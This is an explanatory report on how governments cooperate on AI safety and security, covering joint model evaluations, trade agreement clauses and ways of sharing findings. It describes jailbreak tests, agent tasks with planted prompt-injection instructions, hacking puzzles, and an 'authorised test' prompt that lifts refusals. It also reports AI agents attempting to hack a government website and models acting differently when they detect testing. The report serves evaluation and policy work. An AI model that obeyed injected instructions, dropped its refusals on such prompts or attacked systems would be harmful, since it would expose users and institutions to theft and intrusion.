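# Regulatory Cooperation Between Governments on AI Safety and Security, and the Role of Trade Agreements

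## What would governments cooperate on, and where do trade agreements come in?

Regulatory cooperation is any arrangement by which regulators in different countries inform, consult, align with or rely on one another. It can rest on a treaty, a memorandum between two agencies, or little more than a regular phone call. The definition in the OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* includes all of these, and covers both writing and enforcing rules. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of mostly rich countries that studies how its members govern.) Regulators of medicines, chemicals and banks have worked this way for decades, but cooperation on advanced AI is recent. The first formal partnership between two governments' AI testing bodies dates from April 2024, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*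 (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

Most of this cooperation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments do much of it through safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. The term covers Britain's AI Security Institute as well as Canada's AI Safety Institute.

Trade ministries negotiate trade agreements mainly to open markets, but a growing number of these agreements also contain promises to cooperate on AI.

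### Three aims

Governments might want to do three fairly different things together.

Governments might **align their rules**. Suppose two countries both require developers to guard their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) but specify different protections. A developer then has to satisfy both, and neither regulator can make much use of the other's paperwork. Interoperable standards would reduce this problem, because work done under one counts under the other even if their wording differs. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to develop such standards for AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

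Governments might **share safety and security research** on what a model can do, how its safeguards fail, and what went wrong in an incident. Nine governments and nine companies promised to share some of this on 9 November 2026. In the Government of the Netherlands' text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them.

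Governments might also **coordinate evaluations**, the structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The ITU reports that in their April 2024 partnership, the American and British institutes pledged joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and agreed to share evaluation datasets.

Commitment seems to weaken further down this list. In the British–Canadian text, the two governments "will" act on standards and "will" improve information sharing, but they are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations. A plausible reason is that a joint test requires more from everyone: access to the same model, staff with the right clearances, and a developer willing to deal with two governments at once.

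### Safety and security

People use "safety" and "security" loosely, but the difference affects who can share what with whom. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them by intent. Safety covers unintended failures, such as bugs, badly specified goals or a model pursuing objectives its makers did not want. Security covers deliberate attempts to subvert, manipulate or steal from an AI system. Governments usually also count people using a working model to harm others as a security problem. The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the evidence by experts from many countries, classes this as malicious use, separate from malfunctions and broader social harms, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Here, safety means a model causing harm by accident or by its own behaviour, and security means misuse,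 theft and attack.

A single incident can be both a security and a safety matter. At the end of September 2026, the research firm Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website. The attempt failed, and Canada found no sign that its systems were compromised, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). For Ottawa this was a security matter. If nobody told the agents to do it, it was also a safety failure at whichever company ran them. The researchers saw tactics like those of earlier agents they had traced to OpenAI, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to that company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt*.

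A government can usually publish a method for measuring whether a model deceives its users. It will be much more careful with a working technique for removing a model's safeguards, since that is as useful to an attacker as to a regulator. Britain and Canada plan to send their sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership they share with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, but most countries have no such channel.

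### From loose to tight

Cooperation comes in degrees. The OECD's full typology has eleven categories, but five are enough here. Take two countries that each want developers to test new models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks:

1. **Exchanging information.** Each regulator tells the other what it has found. Neither changes its rules.
2. **Consulting on drafts.** Each sends the other its proposed rule before adopting it, and considers the comments.
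3. **Using common standards.** Both write their rules around the same technical standard for the test, while deciding for themselves who must take it and what happens to a model that fails.
4. **Recognising each other's tests.** A developer takes the test in one country, and the other accepts the result. This is a form of mutual recognition.
5. **Adopting identical rules.** Both countries enact the same requirements.

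According to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, harmonised rules can greatly reduce friction for companies, but they are hard to achieve and get harder as more countries take part. The institute says discussion and information sharing demand less but may achieve less. It adds that there is not much research on these mechanisms.

Identical rules do not guarantee identical treatment, because inspectors in different countries enforce the same text differently; the OECD calls the belief that they do a misperception. Governments also do not strictly need a treaty, or even the other country's agreement, to recognise foreign tests. In April 2020, during a mask shortage, the US Food and Drug Administration let health workers use respirators that met other countries' requirements. A government that trusts another's AI evaluations could accept them in the same way now, but it could not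 on its own make the other government carry out the evaluations or share the results.

### Why not act alone?

The strongest reason for governments to cooperate is that models cross borders. A developer in one country can serve users everywhere, and someone in a second country can use the model to harm people in a third. A national law does little to prevent this when the developer, the model and the test records are all abroad. The OECD's checklist for regulators considering cooperation includes whether foreign parties hold things the regulator needs to do its job, which is true for most countries and most frontier models.

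Governments could also share methods for testing AI models. Working out how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes scarce specialists and a lot of time, but once one government has a method, a second can use it for a small fraction of the cost. This gives governments a good reason to share methods, but also a reason to wait for others to develop them. The OECD lists this kind of free riding among the things that discourage cooperation.

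Repeated testing is the third problem. When rules differ, companies must pay to find out what each country requires, adapt the product, and prove compliance to each authority separately. Regulators also repeat work that their counterparts abroad have already done. The usual precedent for reducing this duplication comes from chemicals, where participating countries accept each other's safety data. The OECD estimates that this system and the related harmonised tools save more than €309 million a year.

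The chemicals scheme is only a loose model for AI, because chemical testing has settled methods, whereas the signatories in Paris were still promising to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The OECD describes the scheme as a rare case in which anyone has quantified the costs and benefits. Go, Lydgate and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory cooperation through trade*, likewise acknowledge a lack of robust quantitative evidence on the harm caused by diverging rules. Savings from cooperating on AI are plausible, but there is too little evidence to rely on them yet, so the case for cooperation rests mainly on cross-border risk and shared knowledge.

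Cooperation takes staff and money to maintain, can leave a country with a rule further from the one it would have chosen, and means giving up some control, or at least appearing to. The OECD also finds that cooperation is easier between economies of different sizes, where one side clearly sets the rules and the other adopts them, than between equals. That is a problem for AI, because the United States, China and the European Union are all large and regulate differently. Neither the United States nor China is listed among the governments that signed in Paris.

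### What a trade agreement is

A trade agreement is a treaty in which two or more countries give each other better trading terms than they give others. The idea of exchanging tariff cuts is fairly modern. *Thinking about the future design of preferential trade agreements* traces it to the Cobden–Chevalier Treaty of 1860 between Britain and France.

Trade agreements have since spread well beyond tariffs. The dataset described in *TAPED Codebook* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025) covers 477 agreements since 2000. Of these, 247 have provisions on electronic commerce or digital trade, and 149 have a dedicated chapter on the subject. Digital economy agreements go furthest, covering matters such as data flows, electronic payments and AI. They may stand alone or rewrite part of an older treaty. The *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (UK government, 2023), for example, replaces the electronic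 commerce section of the two countries' existing free trade agreement.

Negotiators work through the text chapter by chapter but bargain across chapters, so one side may concede on farm goods in return for a concession on data. Ministers then sign the treaty, which usually takes effect only after each country has completed its own legal procedures, often including a vote in parliament, and notified the other. All ten recent American agreements in CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), a comparison by a technology industry association, follow this pattern. Once both sides have notified each other, the wait ranges from none (Cambodia and Taiwan) to 90 days (Indonesia).

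Enforcement sets these treaties apart from a declaration like the one in Paris. A party that thinks the other has broken a promise asks for consultations. If talks fail, it can usually call for a panel of independent experts to rule. A party that loses and still does not comply faces trade penalties, typically higher tariffs on its exports. This procedure, called dispute settlement, rarely covers the whole treaty. The chapter on food, animal and plant health in the US–Korea agreement, for example, encourages cooperation but has no binding dispute settlement, as Go and colleagues point out.

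### One promise, written three ways

The strength of a promise on AI depends on the verb it uses and on whether dispute settlement applies to it. Here are three versions of a hypothetical promise to share safety test results.

- **As a binding duty:** "Each Party shall send the other Party its findings on the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model within 30 days of completing an evaluation."
- **As a best-endeavour clause:** "Each Party shall endeavour to share with the other Party, as appropriate, its findings on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models."
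- **As part of a cooperation chapter:** "The Parties shall cooperate on the evaluation of frontier models, including by exchanging findings on dangerous capabilities, and shall review this work each year in the Committee on Digital Trade. The Dispute Settlement Chapter shall not apply to this Article."

If one government finds that a model can break into hospital networks and doesn't tell its partner, the partner's options depend on which provision applies. Under the binding duty, the partner can point to a missed deadline and, if dispute settlement applies, take the case to a panel. Under the best-endeavour clause, the government that kept quiet can reply that it considered sharing and judged it inappropriate, and the partner can do little more. Under the cooperation chapter, the partner can't take the complaint to a panel, but it can raise it at a scheduled meeting where named officials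 have to answer.

Lawyers partly disagree on how to classify that last version. *A Sustainability Toolkit for Trade Negotiators*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), treats a commitment to cooperate as binding but doubts that this matters, since it is hard to picture anyone forcing a state to cooperate. Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller code cooperation provisions as non-binding unless the treaty makes the obligation explicit, within a specific framework and time. They record separately whether a provision falls under dispute settlement, because a duty can be legally binding even if no panel can rule on it. For a drafter, both views imply that "shall cooperate" has very little effect on its own, and that a provision's effect depends mostly on whether it sets a date, names a body and defines a task.

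Actual treaties often stop well short of that. In their digital economy agreement, Britain and Singapore promise only that they "shall endeavour to cooperate" on areas of mutual interest, and even a firm promise to cooperate would be a weak commitment. IISD argues, however, that a binding commitment is unlikely to be effective if a state lacks the capacity or public support to carry it out, and that looser language can leave room to adjust and may be made firmer later.

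### A chapter, a body, or both

Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, argue that a global AI treaty is improbable and that bilateral trade deals are the only viable way to harmonise AI regulation for now. They want each deal to set up a standing committee on AI, with timelines for turning "shall endeavour" clauses into firm duties. "Only viable" looks too strong, because the American, British and Canadian institutes formed their partnerships without any trade agreement. Go and colleagues find that trade agreements play a secondary part in regulatory cooperation generally and that single-sector agreements are becoming more common, but they too think trade agreements should do more. In 2023 Brookings, the American think tank, took a middle position, in which specialist forums and standards bodies would do the technical work and trade agreements would turn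 their output into commitments.

A government that wants to cooperate on AI safety and security can write a cooperation chapter into its trade agreements, or it can work through a separate arrangement, such as a partnership between two safety institutes or the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the institutes of several countries. If it does both, it must decide which tasks belong in the trade agreements and which are better left to the people who run the tests.

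## How do governments test AI models together?

Most joint testing goes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through its safety institute or an equivalent office. The members have published three joint testing exercises and one guide to good practice.

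Some governments also test models in pairs. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, reported that the American and British institutes had jointly tested a model from the developer Anthropic.

### How the Network began, and how it lost the word "safety"

The first AI safety institutes appeared around the summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, according to Time. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the American think tank CSIS, Italy and Germany signed the statement and were potential members of the international network of institutes. But the United States announced that September that Kenya would fill the last spot for now.

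The ten members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their mission statement, the members described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

They changed the name a year later, at a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It also says that trust helps people adopt AI, but gives no reason for removing "safety" from the name.

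The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and part of the standards agency NIST, was more open about its aims. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI says it seeks technical practices in the Network that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promises to keep advocating for US interests there.

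This may be partly a retreat from safety, but governments with quite different views on AI risk can work together on measurement, and a narrower remit may have helped to keep the United States involved.

### The first exercise: one model, three benchmarks

Shortly before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this as a proof of concept for international testing. The institutes did not need Meta's permission to run the model because anyone can download it.

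They used three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The American institute ran one of them in 14 languages and found that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who did what in all three exercises. The other members contributed "input", but the institutes' report does not name them.

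### The second exercise: do safeguards work outside English?

Members presented their second exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). They translated these into nine more languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

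A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Annotators at the institutes judged the same answers, and their verdict counted when it differed from the third model's.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not say which model was which. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to these only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

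Some of the good scores probably reflect misunderstood prompts more than caution. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin.

The automatic judge was not reliable enough to use alone. It disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In a typical disagreement, a model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

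Japan and Australia also ran the tests themselves, in Japanese and Mandarin, on slightly different computing set-ups. Japan's figures look worse than Singapore's. In Japan's run, attacks on one model in Japanese succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with roughly half in the main results. But Japan scored its run automatically, whereas people made the final scoring decisions in the main results, so the gap could come from the scoring, the set-up or both.

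Annotators also disagreed with each other. One model gave similar answers in French and English when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection. The French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, and the English one didn't. Canada's annotators pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tests anything illegal in Canada, where the copyright has expired. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote. The rest may come from the annotators.

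### The third exercise: agents

In July 2025 all the members except the United States moved on to testing agents, which are models that use tools and take several steps on their own. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* describes the main aim as improving testing methods, not ranking models. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both halves of the exercise.

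Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that nothing could go wrong in the real world. There were three kinds of task:

- **Openly malicious requests**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- **Innocent requests with a trap**, where a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the job and didn't fall for the trap.
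- **Innocent requests that are easy to get wrong**, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passed if it finished safely or asked for clarification.

One agent passed 46% of tasks on average, with rates from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The other averaged 23%. These rates are well below those in the chat exercise, but the models, tasks and risks were all different, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to keep safe. The two automatic judges also did worse, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

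These pass rates are hard to interpret because an agent can fail through lack of skill as well as by acting dangerously. In English, around 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. Lack of skill can also make an agent look safe. Canada found that planted instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, and suspects that the agents weren't good enough at following Farsi instructions to obey them. If so, the agents will become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

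Canada and France also reported different English pass rates for the same agent, 57.1% and 60%. The lower figure matches 89 passes out of 156 tasks. Leaving eight unclassifiable tasks out of the total would raise it to 60%, but the institutes don't say whether this explains the difference.

Britain led the other half, on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models puzzles that required them to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. With the standard prompt, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the easier set of 79 puzzles, but only 10.5% on the harder set of 40. The other model succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%.

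The institutes then changed one setting at a time and found that the choice of puzzle set mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents worked around the missing tool. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), led to almost no extra puzzles being solved.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one of the models perform worse, but the report names one model in its detailed analysis and a different one in its summary. South Korea varied the temperature for an agent in Singapore's half and saw no significant effect, so testers probably have to check the effect of temperature for each model.

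Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the models. In one puzzle the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A search of the logs found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Publishing only the final scores would have made both models look weaker than they may be.

### Who runs the tests?

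Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and Britain led part of all three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud and phishing tasks for the third, but Singapore ran them, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Public documents can't show whether the two countries chose this arrangement or lacked the means to do more.

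A government that joins to gain testing capacity will get to comment on methods, contribute tasks and see results, but it may not be able to repeat the test afterwards. The automatic judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was well placed to notice the problem in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring.

Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise by October 2026. Since then, as far as is publicly known, the members' shared work has been on written guidance.

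### What did the members agree on in San Diego?

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

1. say what an evaluation is for before running it;
2. explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
3. decide whether they want the model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly;
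4. check their results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts;
5. describe each evaluation separately in their reports;
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
7. state their uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
8. consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of this, but it is harder to put into practice. For example, the main results of the language exercise come from a single run per language.

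The members left five questions open. Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm? What should evaluators do first when money and staff are short? How much should they publish if details could help someone misuse a model? How flexible should report templates be? How should they test whole AI systems, rather than the models inside them?

By July, individual institutes had published papers on three of these, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France advised evaluators with limited resources to work out first which decision a test will inform, and to begin with light tests. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding material such as jailbreak techniques and data on biological or cyber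 threats. The Network has not adopted these papers as common positions.

### The July 2026 guide, step by step

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first guide, the *Best Practice* document, in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators (testers outside the company that built the model). It covers only automated evaluations, in which software or another model does the grading, and focuses mostly on tests of what a model can do.

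The guide doesn't cover tests of safeguards, agents, or how a model tends to behave, nor studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. So it leaves out the main subjects of the Network's own second and third exercises. The members say they will turn to agents next.

For example, an evaluator using the guide might want to know whether a model could help someone fix mistakes in dangerous laboratory work with viruses.

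The evaluator first writes down why it is running the test and exactly what the test measures. For example, it could write "ability to diagnose a failed virology procedure from a written description" instead of "biological risk", which is too vague, and note that the test does not measure hands-on skill. The evaluator should also explain why the measured ability matters in the real world.

**Choosing tests.** The evaluator next surveys existing benchmarks and reads some of their questions to check that they fit the objective. A benchmark is little use if all the best models already score near the top, or if its questions and answers have leaked into the model's training data. It also helps to have human experts' scores on the same questions, because a model's score of 40% on a virology test could be poor or alarming depending on what a virologist would get.

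Evaluators often have to adjust the prompt and settings to find out what a model can do, which the guide calls capability elicitation. These adjustments can end up tailored to the particular questions in the test, so the guide recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for early experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

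With 200 questions, that could mean 4, 150 and 46. A final score of 50% on only 46 questions would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and advises evaluators to work out in advance how many questions they need.

The evaluator starts with small runs to catch bugs, repeats each question several times, and checks a sample of the automatic grades against human ones. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores also helps, since a badly configured copy of a model can perform worse than the original. A model with internet access may cheat by looking up the answers, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently.

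**Reporting results.** The evaluator keeps full logs and records the model version, the prompts, the settings, the company hosting the model and whether its safeguards were on. The report includes a measure of uncertainty for each score and any signs that the model detected it was being tested. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, including what score should worry a government.

### When can two results be compared?

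The Network's guide separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators grade them. Grading should be the same for every model, but whether the prompts and settings should also match depends on what evaluators want to learn. They should keep the prompts and settings constant to find out whether a prompt suits one model better than another. If they want to find out the most each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable.

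A made-up example shows how much these choices can matter. An institute gives a model 100 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model solves 40 puzzles every time, 30 on half of its attempts, and the other 30 never. Its average success rate is 55%, but if the institute counts a puzzle as solved when any attempt works, the score is 70%.

Suppose a second institute removes a programming tool that the model needs for ten of the puzzles it always solved. A third institute keeps the tool but adds a line to the prompt saying that the test is authorised, and the model solves five puzzles it had refused to try.

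| Set-up | Average over all attempts | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, all tools | 55% | 70% |
| One tool removed | 45% | 60% |
| Prompt says the test is authorised | 60% | 75% |

The same model scores anywhere from 45% to 75%. If one government reported the lowest score and another the highest, their ministers might think the scores came from different models.

The real exercises suggest that grading deserves particular attention. On one set of 400 Japanese answers in the second exercise, the automatic judge marked 41 as unacceptable, while people marked those 41 and another 40, so the share of acceptable answers was about 90% under automatic grading and 80% under human grading. How evaluators count repeated attempts also matters, because in the third exercise one model solved 45 of the 79 easier hacking puzzles on some attempts but not others. Removing a tool made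 less difference than in the example above, which the institutes learned only by trying it.

Governments can compare results from tests that aren't identical, but they need enough detail about each test for a second institute to rerun it, or at least work out why its own number is different.

### What the Network cannot do

The Network is based on a statement of intent and a mission statement, not a treaty. Members decide how much to take part, and the United States did not join the third exercise. The guide is advisory, and its closest link to regulation is a footnote about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

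The Network also can't make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fix a problem that a test reveals. Some members may have such powers in their own countries, but the Network doesn't gain them. It needs the developer's consent to get access to an unreleased or closed model. Hersey reported in late 2024 that Britain seemed to be leaning away from requiring companies to submit their models for testing.

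The joint exercises have mostly avoided this by using open models. That works well for comparing methods, but it gives governments little practice with the situation they would probably care about most, in which several institutes want to test a company's much more capable model before its release. The institutes would have to agree on who gets access, who sees the results and what the developer may keep secret. Even if they all ran the test to the same standard, no member would be legally bound to accept another's result.

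## How do governments share safety research and warnings?

Governments learn about AI models from joint tests, research they fund, intelligence work and incidents. Outside trade agreements, they share this knowledge in several ways, which differ mostly in who may see the material and what stops it from spreading.

| What they share | Who may see it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Anyone | Nothing, so authors leave out dangerous details |
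| Jointly funded research | Funders and researchers first, then usually anyone | Grant terms, sometimes with a review before publication |
| Know-how, through staff exchanges | The host institute, then the home institute | Clearances and confidentiality agreements |
| Sensitive findings | A small number of officials with clearance | Secrecy laws, secure networks and the sender's control over onward sharing |
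| Incident alerts | The office that receives them, then whoever can act | Handling rules, if the two sides have agreed any |

These are the usual arrangements. The published texts of AI partnerships mostly leave such details out.

### Publishing and funding

In May 2024 Britain and Canada said they expected their safety institutes to work together on international reports about AI risk, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). The main report, the International AI Safety Report, has since had a 2026 edition, though Britain and Canada were only partly responsible for it.

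Joint funding can pay for research that each government might otherwise leave to the others. In the same 2024 text, the two institutes planned a research programme with their American counterpart on "systemic AI safety", meaning protecting the parts of society where people use AI. The text gave no budget. The two governments did not mention the programme when they renewed their partnership in October 2026, though the work may have moved elsewhere.

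Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its funders include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, other public bodies, charities, and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 Britain announced that the fund had grown to £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

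The researchers' findings will take longer to judge. Some of the money also comes from companies whose models the institutes may test. That doesn't make the research unreliable, but governments that want research clearly independent of developers would probably have to pay for more of it themselves.

### Britain and Canada, 2024 and 2026

The UK–Canada partnership is one of the better documented arrangements between two governments. It has a 2024 version and a 2026 renewal, neither of which is a treaty. In 2024 the governments announced their "intent" to collaborate and said they would work towards a memorandum of understanding. The renewal, which the Cabinet Office published as a news story, has no deadlines or budget.

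| | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The science of AI safety | AI security |
| Standards | Support AI safety standards, exchange information on each country's work and foster alignment | Develop interoperable security standards and pick priorities for common international ones |
| Information | Share expertise on testing | Improve sharing, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
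| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Explore staff exchanges |
| Evaluations | Strengthen existing testing | Hold regular exchanges on methods and explore coordinated evaluations |
| Computing power | Share it, including Britain's priority access to a national facility | No mention |

The governments' plans for standards have become more specific. In 2024 they backed the development of AI safety standards and hoped to encourage alignment on safety, but they now plan to develop interoperable security standards together.

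The partners seem to have become less ambitious about staff exchanges. In 2024 they said they "will put measures in place" for secondments (temporary postings to the other institute), but two years later they were only "exploring" exchanges. Perhaps the first scheme never started, or the new exchanges would involve more sensitive work and need new rules. The renewal doesn't report how many people, if any, have moved between the institutes.

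If the scheme did stall, that is a pity, because much of what a good tester knows is hard to write down. Someone who spends six months with another team learns which results the team distrusts and which shortcuts it takes. The American and British institutes also agreed to transfer experts and share access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. (Britain's institute still had "Safety" in its name then.) The host can use clearances and confidentiality agreements to limit what visitors see, but visitors will still remember what they saw after they go home.

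Britain and Canada can already share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, which have legal protections and vetted staff, so they don't need to invent a secure system for AI. Members of the Five Eyes cyber security partnership also issued a joint public warning in June 2026, calling on organisations to act on the fast-changing cyber risks from AI.

Intelligence channels serve people with security clearances, which an AI specialist at a safety institute may not have. They also leave out many governments. Only two of the nine that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, Britain and Canada, belong to Five Eyes. France and Japan belong to the Network and run their own evaluations, but they would need another channel.

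The partnership has continued since the ministers who agreed it in 2024 left their posts. The renewal provides for regular technical exchanges but describes no findings from the first two years.

### Why are dangerous findings so hard to share?

Findings about dangerous capabilities are often the most useful to share and the most harmful to leak. Suppose British testers find that pasting a short passage of text before any question stops a frontier model from refusing to answer. To check whether this also works on models that Canadians build and use, Canada would need the exact text, not just a general warning. But anyone who obtained the text could use it immediately, without special skill.

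The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each government that receives the text has a 2% chance of leaking it, and leaks happen independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

- 2% with one partner;
- about 8% with four partners, the number Britain has in Five Eyes;
- about 15% with eight partners, the number of other governments that signed in Paris.

The 2% figure is invented, and real leaks wouldn't be independent, but the calculation shows why governments might prefer to share their worst findings in small groups, even when they trust every member.

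A technique for misusing an AI model can stay dangerous for longer if anyone can download the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can often block the technique within days, and after that a leak matters much less. But nobody can recall downloaded copies, so the technique may work on them for years. Other governments then have more reason to want a warning, because they can't count on the developer to fix the problem, but the government sending it also has more reason to withhold the details.

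The institute could get round this by splitting a finding into parts. It could publish which model it tested, what kind of weakness it found and how serious the weakness seems. It could give its test method and detailed scores to partner institutes, and give the exact text only to the developer and a few officials who can use it to protect others. Canada's institute recommended a similar split in its paper on what to publish.

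Delaying publication can also help. People who find flaws in ordinary software commonly tell the maker first and publish after the repair. This works less well if an AI model has given correct advice about a pathogen, because the advice remains correct after the model is updated.

Governments can also borrow rules for handling shared information. Cyber security teams label messages using the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four main levels. "Red" is for the individual recipients only, "amber" for people who need to know within the recipients' organisations and among their clients, "green" for the wider security community, and "clear" for everyone. The labels have no legal force of their own and rely on trust. Intelligence partners usually go further and require the recipient to ask the sender before passing anything on.

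Strict rules can keep a warning from the people who need it. A Canadian official who receives a British report through an intelligence channel may be unable to show it to Japan, or to the company that could repair the model. Commercial secrecy also limits sharing. Developers often give institutes early access to a model in confidence, and an institute that passes on too much may find it harder to get access next time.

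The more dangerous a finding is, the more its usefulness depends on governments having already settled who holds which clearance, who may forward what, and whom to call at each developer. These questions are hard to settle after the danger is discovered.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026, several governments tried to extend this cooperation beyond pairs of close allies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models was launched at the UN General Assembly three days later. The Cabinet Office lists Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, among the Call's signatories.

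The Call is a political appeal, not a treaty. Its clearest effect so far is on later diplomacy, since the signatories of the Paris Declaration named it among the efforts that prepared the way for them. In *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls at the UN that week for pacing and coordination but argued that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

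Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that some speakers at the UN Security Council's meeting on 23 September made practical requests about warnings. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new vulnerabilities.

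The definition of an incident affects which warnings governments share. If one government counts every attempted break-in by an AI agent as an incident and another counts only successful ones, the first will send many alerts that the second ignores, and the second may not report attempts that the first would want to know about.

### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 takes up several of these requests. The full text from the Government of the Netherlands contains three commitments:

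1. **A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.** Common technical standards and testing tools would support it, with particular attention to cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control.
2. **Responsibility for everyone involved, according to their role.** Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Policy makers recognise the need for laws that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
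3. **Information sharing, incident reporting and early warning.** This covers communication between governments, between companies, and between the two.

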